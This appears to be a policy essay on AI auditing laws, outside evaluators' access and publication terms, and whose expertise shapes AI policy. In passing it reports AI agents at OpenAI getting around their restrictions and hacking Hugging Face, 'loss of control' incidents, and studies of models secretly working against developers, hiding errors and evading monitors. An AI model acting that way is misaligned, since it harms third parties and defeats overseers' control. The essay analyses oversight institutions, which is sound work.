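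Groves and colleagues use "third party" only for an assessor that has no contract with the organisation it assesses. Every Illinois auditor will have a contract with the company it audits, and so will be a second party by that definition.

#### California

Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who register must give the state their contact details, a short description of their services, any certificates they hold, and a written procedure that refers to the standards they use. They don't need a degree, an examination or minimum experience, though each audit team must collectively have the right skills. The state must also announce that registration is not an endorsement, so registering will be closer to appearing in a business directory than to holding a medical licence.

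Unlike such a list, however, the register has a process for removing auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The state agency that runs the register may then investigate and remove an auditor after giving notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Unlike other auditors, accountants can meet the law's requirements on independence and the contents of reports by following their own profession's rules. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates. In Abbott's terms, accountants have extended their jurisdiction into AI before AI safety researchers have secured one of their own.

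Earlier drafts of the law would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after they finish. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction. Someone who had important responsibilities for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it.

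At a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce called a register of auditors premature because there were no objective standards for judging them, according to Citizen Portal's summary. The law partly allows for this lack of standards, since auditors must follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

The register may at first have little to do with frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first of its kind in the United States, so California's frontier law does not create demand for such audits. AB 1405 appears to cover only audits under California law, so someone who audits a developer for Illinois would probably not need to register.

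Audits under SB 813 are voluntary. By 2028 the same agency must decide how to recognise "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It must also set procedures for suspending them, taking account of problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have given companies legal protection for taking part. An early version gave the developer of a certified system a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage, and a later one let courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle a case. Companies therefore have less reason to volunteer, but they also get less legal protection from a lenient audit.

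#### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois will accept compliance with designated federal rules in place of its own only if those rules require equivalent independent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

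### What if one client pays most of the bills?

Suppose a specialist firm earns $5 million a year, $3 million of it from auditing one developer. The firm discovers that the developer released a model without running a safety test promised in its framework. The firm thinks a mild report would carry a 10% risk of losing the contract and a frank one a 50% risk. Being frank would therefore cost it an expected $1.2 million of next year's income (the additional 40% risk times $3 million), almost a quarter of the total.

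For a large accounting firm with income of $300 million, the same expected loss would be 0.4% of income. The firm would also risk losing its many other clients if they learned that it had hidden the problem. A large firm can therefore more easily be frank, unless it also sells the developer tax advice or consulting and could lose those fees too.

Illinois would probably allow the specialist to do the audit. The Act forbids an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer without defining the term, but it expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit. It also forbids payment that depends on the result, but the specialist would still be under pressure because it could lose next year's contract. The specialist would have to disclose conflicts of interest, but the Act does not specifically require it to publish what share of its income comes from the developer.

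California's rules are stricter but vague. AB 1405 bars an auditor from having a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and getting 60% of its income from a single client could well count. But reasonable pay is not "by itself" a conflict, so the firm could argue that it complies. The agency could settle the question by regulation and could also set a limit for the organisations it recognises under SB 813.

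Capping the share of income an auditor can earn from one client would favour accountants with plenty of other business over the specialists who know most about the models. Under a 15% cap, a firm that did only frontier audits would need at least seven clients of similar size. If eight developers were large enough to need an audit, only one such firm could comply.

The example shows that a dependent auditor has a reason to be lenient, but such auditors may not act on it. Illinois's lead auditors must sign their reports, and many will care about their reputation. The first audits under the Act are not due until 2028, so there is no track record yet.

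### Would another arrangement work better?

Registration gives auditors something to lose. If the specialist hid the missing test and the state found out, removal from the register could cost it all $5 million of next year's income. Disclosing the missing test would cost it $1.2 million, so on money alone the firm has reason to disclose only if it thinks its chance of being caught and removed is above 24%. Whistleblower protection raises that chance, but restrictions on what auditors may copy or remove from the developer's premises lower it because they leave less evidence.

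A rotation rule would require a developer to change auditors every few years. In its last year, the auditor would have no renewal to lose, and it would know that its successor might find what it had missed. In earlier years the developer could still replace it, unless the law fixed the whole term in advance. Rotation also requires several competent firms, and each new auditor would have to learn how the developer works.

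With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the Act, so collecting the money should be feasible. But pooling does little if developers still choose their auditors, because a specialist auditor would still need the developer it audits to hire it again.

Under public appointment, an agency would assign an auditor to each developer, as governments sometimes do in other industries. If the agency ignored how critical past reports had been, being frank would no longer hurt a specialist's chances of getting work. But the agency would need enough expertise to choose well, and auditors might start trying to please officials instead of developers. An agency that had praised a company's safety might not welcome a report that contradicted that assessment.

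Public appointment, pooled fees and fixed terms would together protect the specialist best. Registration would still be useful for removing bad auditors. All three laws let the company choose its auditor, which is the most important source of pressure.

### Who can meet the entry terms?

A small non-profit could probably register in California. The annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and SB 813 allows non-profits and universities to seek recognition. They would still have to keep records for ten years and assemble a team with the necessary skills. Finding clients is likely to be harder, because a company that can choose its auditor has little reason to pick one of its critics.

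AI ethics auditors have less to offer under the Illinois Act because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harms such as a lending system unfairly rejecting thousands of applicants. The definition covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

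California's register suits them better, since it covers any AI system that needs controls to comply with state law, including laws against discrimination. One auditor told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand". A sociologist who knows how discrimination works in housing, for example, may be better than an engineer at choosing a fairness test.

Affected communities have no guaranteed role in any of the three laws. In Illinois they can read the redacted report. Under AB 1405 they can report an auditor's misconduct, but the auditor only has to give its audit report to the company, so they may never see the evidence they need to do so. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

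This is the clearest sign of closure in the three laws, because only people who already have standing in the field or the industry are guaranteed a place. The agency could still invite others, and it could count AI ethics auditors as safety experts, in line with the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour.

AB 1405 could also affect people who don't want to join the profession. From 2029, nobody may conduct a covered audit, even for free, without registering. A community group that tests a chatbot's answers for bias shouldn't have to register, because the law concerns audits of a company's internal controls. It is less clear whether a non-profit would have to register if it examined a landlord's AI system for a tenants' union to see whether the system's safeguards meet state law. The agency could settle this by exempting unpaid investigations in the public interest.

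## What can researchers outside the companies examine and say?

From 2028, statutory auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to see a frontier developer's documents. Other outsiders who want to check a company's safety claims can examine only what the company lets them see, and some need its permission to publish what they find.

Their access falls into four levels:

| Level | Who grants it | What the researcher can see | Who controls publication |
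|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The company, to anyone who accepts its terms | The model's answers, with the normal safeguards on | The researcher, though the company can close the account |
| Researcher programme | The company, to applicants it picks | Mostly the same models, free or at lower cost | Usually the researcher, within the programme's terms |
| Contracted testing before release | The company, by invitation | An unreleased model, sometimes with weaker safeguards, and selected documents | Often the company, which may review the text first |
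| A place inside the company | The company, by negotiation | Some training records, internal tests and staff | Anything from company approval to free publication with redactions |

Anyone who uses a public chatbot can find many of its faults, for example by asking it for dangerous instructions or comparing the career advice it gives to men and women. But ordinary users cannot test an unreleased model or find out what the company rewarded a model for in training. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can also study its internal computations on their own machines. Researcher programmes mainly reduce the cost of this kind of work.

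Contracted testers see models earlier than other outside researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Another company declined to name its testers, so readers could not judge their competence or independence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it accepts access and free use of models. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

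Some invited reviewers check a company's reasoning as well as its models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy and a draft of its internal review, and METR interviewed key employees.

### Testing without an invitation

Suppose an independent researcher suspects that a chatbot will help someone stalk a former partner if the request is indirect enough. She opens an ordinary account and accepts terms that forbid users to get around the safeguards. To test her suspicion, she has to try to get around them, perhaps hundreds of times with small variations. The company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish her from a stalker, and it may close her account before she has enough results to draw a conclusion. Opening a second account could break the terms again.

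If a researcher finds a fault by breaking a company's terms of use, she has to decide whom to tell. Many companies have an address for reporting security holes, but the staff who read those reports may not deal with harmful advice from a model. She could publish, but her paper would show how she broke the terms. The company could threaten to sue her for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. The case might well fail, but she would need a lawyer to defend herself. A university or newspaper may have lawyers who can advise its staff, so the threat is more likely to stop an independent researcher.

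Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments for companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would offer a legal safe harbour by not suing people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. They would offer a technical safe harbour by not closing those people's accounts. The stalking researcher needs both, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

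Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal safe harbour was that a company should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion at the time. If a company can call a study malicious after reading it, the researchers whose findings embarrass it most have the least protection.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other researchers extended the idea by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, so the centre would let our researcher file one report instead of finding the right person at five companies.

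Developers have adopted only parts of this. In the 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action against security researchers for accidental, good-faith violations, and waived any terms of use that would interfere with their work. Researchers had to test only the systems it listed and keep their findings confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. This resembles the legal safe harbour, but OpenAI controlled when researchers could publish, and a policy about security flaws does not obviously cover bad advice about stalking.

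By late 2026, there was little sign that any leading developer had fully adopted both safe harbours for research on model behaviour. The larger changes that year concerned access for people the companies chose.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. In August they published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which described the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

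The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two more days. In their second draft they said that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them a fuller set. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned were often unreliable.

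The investigation covered dates chosen by OpenAI and was limited to seven questions. It excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July, before the visit, METR had proposed that investigators ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would deal with the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The invited team could explain a great deal about what the agents had done, but it had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's remedies would work, and it examined only one case. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a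 "loss of control".

The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work even if OpenAI objected. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but a company that wanted to hide something important would have had to let them disclose the removal or persuade them to sign a false statement.

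In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies, which was enough to create this pressure without any threat. Few researchers would disclose such pressure in writing, though most in that position would feel it.

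A commenter on the report's LessWrong version blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that a law might have to compel companies to accept it. That would remove the pressure described in the footnote, because crash investigators do not depend on an airline's invitation for future access.

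### A desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

Negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recalls that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had later become more flexible. The companies eventually announced these arrangements, among others:

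| Evaluator | Host | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
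| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

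#### Anthropic

METR got the widest access. Since October, six of its staff have had desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, the six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

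Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where it investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval.

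In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would not meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

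METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had published similar reviews before it had a desk at Anthropic, so the new ones do not show how much the added access contributes.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All are working on short or narrowly defined projects. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR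 that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, carried by Boise State Public Radio).

Apollo has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), partly to study whether training gives models a reason to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms of the placement, if Apollo found records of a training run that rewarded a model for hiding its errors, it could publish that conclusion. OpenAI could ask it to redact the records if they were confidential, but not just because they looked bad. Apollo could then tell readers how much the redaction weakened the evidence.

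If an engineer wanted to tell Apollo's team that managers knew about the problem, the team could have that conversation only if OpenAI had approved the engineer in advance or the team had first involved OpenAI. Apollo announced, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that it may publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

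If Transluce found something similar in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it could not publish any of the results. It would still give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce has also promised to list every request for access that OpenAI declined.

The most useful thing these assessors won is the right to describe what they were not allowed to see. This helps outsiders hold the company to account even when the evidence stays secret, though readers may not be able to tell a harmless refusal from a damaging one.

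Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms confirm both points. Mowshowitz is less critical. He thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily, but has not kept Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That will be a statutory auditor's main job under the Illinois law.

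#### What has happened since?

In October, before it announced the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, the dismissals have made the assessors' interviews less useful, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

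OpenAI continued to work with outsiders and allowed them to report problems. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly wrote that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised and had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing negotiations. He said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man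 identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale considered the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's reports had no publication date.

The dispute could count for or against the arrangement. Apollo started work without a settled scope, which suggests that the contract left too much open. But Apollo also complained publicly about its host within three weeks of announcing the pilot, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had expected to lose all its access as a result.

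### What may insiders and critics say?

Former employees know things that a visitor would not find in a few weeks, but a contract may stop them from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left without signing.

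Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were satisfied or because they were bound by a contract.

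California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects current employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

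That list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR about a danger would have to look for protection elsewhere, perhaps in California's general whistleblower law. The evaluators are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 does not appear to protect them either. If Balesni and Korbak are right about why they lost their jobs, it was over conversations with outsiders who are not on the list.

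Critics who never worked for a company can face legal pressure too. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its change of corporate structure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill.

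Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who by then owned a rival. Both groups said they had taken no money from him. Courts allow parties to ask outsiders for relevant evidence, and the brief is a fair reason to ask Encode about its funding, but a weaker reason to ask for messages to legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

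Calvin continued to speak publicly, and Mowshowitz's article a year later includes his criticism of the terms that OpenAI gave METR. But he is a lawyer at an organisation that was willing to fight. An unpaid researcher who gets a similar demand has to find a lawyer before deciding whether to answer it, and others who hear about the case may choose to study a different company.

### Who gets through the vetting?

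Companies have good security reasons to choose carefully who sees their unreleased models. Tests of a model's hacking ability sometimes run with its safeguards lowered, and in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that tests by two outside partners had spread beyond their intended boundaries. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR reported the same month that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A company that let any interested student see an unreleased model would risk other people's safety.

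The work also requires money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and few independent researchers could have paid for the computing it used in its six days at OpenAI. The work would be somewhat concentrated in a few organisations even if the companies had no preference about whom they let in.

But the companies' choices reinforce that concentration. OpenAI named METR and Apollo as outside testers in 2025, and both now have places inside the company. The best qualification for examining an unreleased model is having examined one before, and only a developer can provide that experience. Developers also benefit from cooperating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with varied outside testers. Evaluators and companies therefore both have a reason to stay on good terms, and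 neither has much to gain from a harsh critic.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, and a bank cannot turn one down because it dislikes the questions. Security concerns can justify background checks, locked rooms and a ban on copying files, all of which a public agency could impose, but they do not explain why the company being examined should also pick the examiners and agree the questions with them.

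Security is an even weaker reason to deny protection to people who test publicly available products. The researcher studying stalking needs no secret documents, and a stalker could find the same fault she can. The tasks announced for embedded evaluators mostly concern deception, monitoring, loss of control and weapons, so people who study discrimination or surveillance still depend mainly on public access. A safe harbour would help them without giving anyone new access to a company's systems, but the company would still need a fair way to decide who is acting in good faith.

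## Whose expertise counts in policy debate?

Governments choose whose advice on AI to take, much as AI companies choose which outside researchers may examine their unreleased models. Few ministers or legislators can judge the research themselves, so most rely on credentials such as a seat on an expert panel, a fellowship that places specialists in government offices, or a job at a well-known AI company.

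### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed that they needed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist in Montreal, to lead it. The second edition, the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, without recommending policies.

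As chair, Bengio chose the writers for the first edition of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The principles and procedures for that edition give the chair the final decision on the scope, the writing team and the wording. They call for a range of backgrounds but do not require open applications.

The 2026 edition names 33 writers. Fourteen listed a university as their affiliation, and four a research institute such as Inria in France. Twelve came from think tanks and small research organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI. One worked for a British government agency, and two were independent. Nearly all the employers are in North America or Europe, and the clearest exception is Concordia AI in Beijing. The writers' disciplines are not listed, but the 24 senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and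 the sociologist Alondra Nelson as well as many computer scientists.

No writer listed a frontier developer as an employer, though one works for Apollo Research, which tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on a draft, as did 13 other companies and 30 organisations listed as civil society. The second list applies that label loosely, since it includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, and five of the 30 employed one of the writers. The companies probably had more influence through the evidence they produce than through their comments. For example, the writers drew on AI companies' own security analyses to describe how criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

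Governments choose the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's July 2025 notice about the report names 31 members. At least 17 worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation, and only four are listed as professors or academics. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. By February 2026 the panel had nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, but none from the United States. The panel's "experts" are often officials whom their governments trust. Choosing them makes sense for a project meant to give governments a common view of the facts, but being chosen is weak evidence of scientific knowledge.

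A panel member, who may be a government lawyer, can put an objection on record more easily than a scientist who helped to write the chapter. Under the 2024 procedures, the chair first looks for consensus on the panel and settles any dispute that remains. Members who still disagree with the near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A UK government summary updated in July 2025 still describes this arrangement. The procedures do not offer this option to writers who lose an argument or to civil society groups whose comments the writers reject.

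The writers deal with some of their disagreements by describing several possible futures. In their summary, progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Sayash Kapoor, who expects gradual change, could agree with that, and so could Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has studied how AI might rapidly speed up its own development. A minister who reads the summary learns that the future is uncertain, but not which experts expect which outcome. According to a disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of any individual contributor.

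The report's choice of subjects probably matters more to AI ethics researchers than its choice of contributors. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition leaves them out and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio's reasons were that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high and that a narrower scope would complement a new United Nations panel. Nelson and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who both work on AI's social effects, contributed to the 2026 edition even though it excludes much of what AI ethics researchers study. In 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, had already criticised the project's limited scope and small set of stakeholders.

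### Two other panels

The United Nations recruited its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI more openly. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, the UN received more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026. IISD, which reports on international negotiations, lists members from Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Senegal, and two each from China, Germany and the United States.

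The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended open nominations and a ban on experts with direct ties to industry or government. The UN took applications but did not exclude company staff. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, along with the journalist Maria Ressa.

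The European Union's scientific panel has more direct power, because its 60 members advise the office that enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, they serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. Most are academics, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, so anyone can check them for ties to companies or funders.

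AI safety researchers have done well on this panel. Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, joined in June 2026 (*CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed*, 2026). The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report. In October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, a subject many academics had dismissed as fringe a few years earlier.

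### How a fellow gets into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, places people who understand AI or biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the application process for fellows starting in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need to know their subject but don't need policy experience, and Horizon values ability more than formal credentials.

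From January to March, those who get in train remotely and part-time, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Almost everyone finds a host, and most receive several offers.

Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. It added the senior level this year. Each fellow also gets $20,000 for benefits and professional development, and up to $3,000 to move to Washington. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks and stay for six months, while the others stay for a year, with a possible second term. The host doesn't pay the fellow's salary, which makes the offer attractive to an office with a small staff budget.

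Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Like other programmes' placement rates, this figure cannot isolate the fellowship's effect, but it does show that fellows often stay in policy work after their temporary placements end.

TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technical fellows in Congress. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes a fellowship that sent students to Washington for a summer, some of them to public interest organisations. The fellowship gives people interested in AI ethics a route into policy work, but a summer student is unlikely to have as much influence as a specialist who stays for a year or two.

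### The charge that a network captured policy

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Politico accused Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, of using Horizon to push Congress towards its own concerns about AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

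Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench those companies and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

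Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

Politico found a document that complicates the denial about screening. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also wanted ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. That wording was no longer on Horizon's website when the article appeared.

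Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, summarised the story as covert influence. "Covert" is too strong for the placements, because Politico found many of them on Horizon's own website. It fits Horizon's funding better, since Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of it still came from Open Philanthropy.

#### What has changed since 2023?

The criticism has since come from the right as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published after August 2025, focuses on limits on chip exports to China. It reports that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had influenced the bill. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI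 adviser, made a related charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups.

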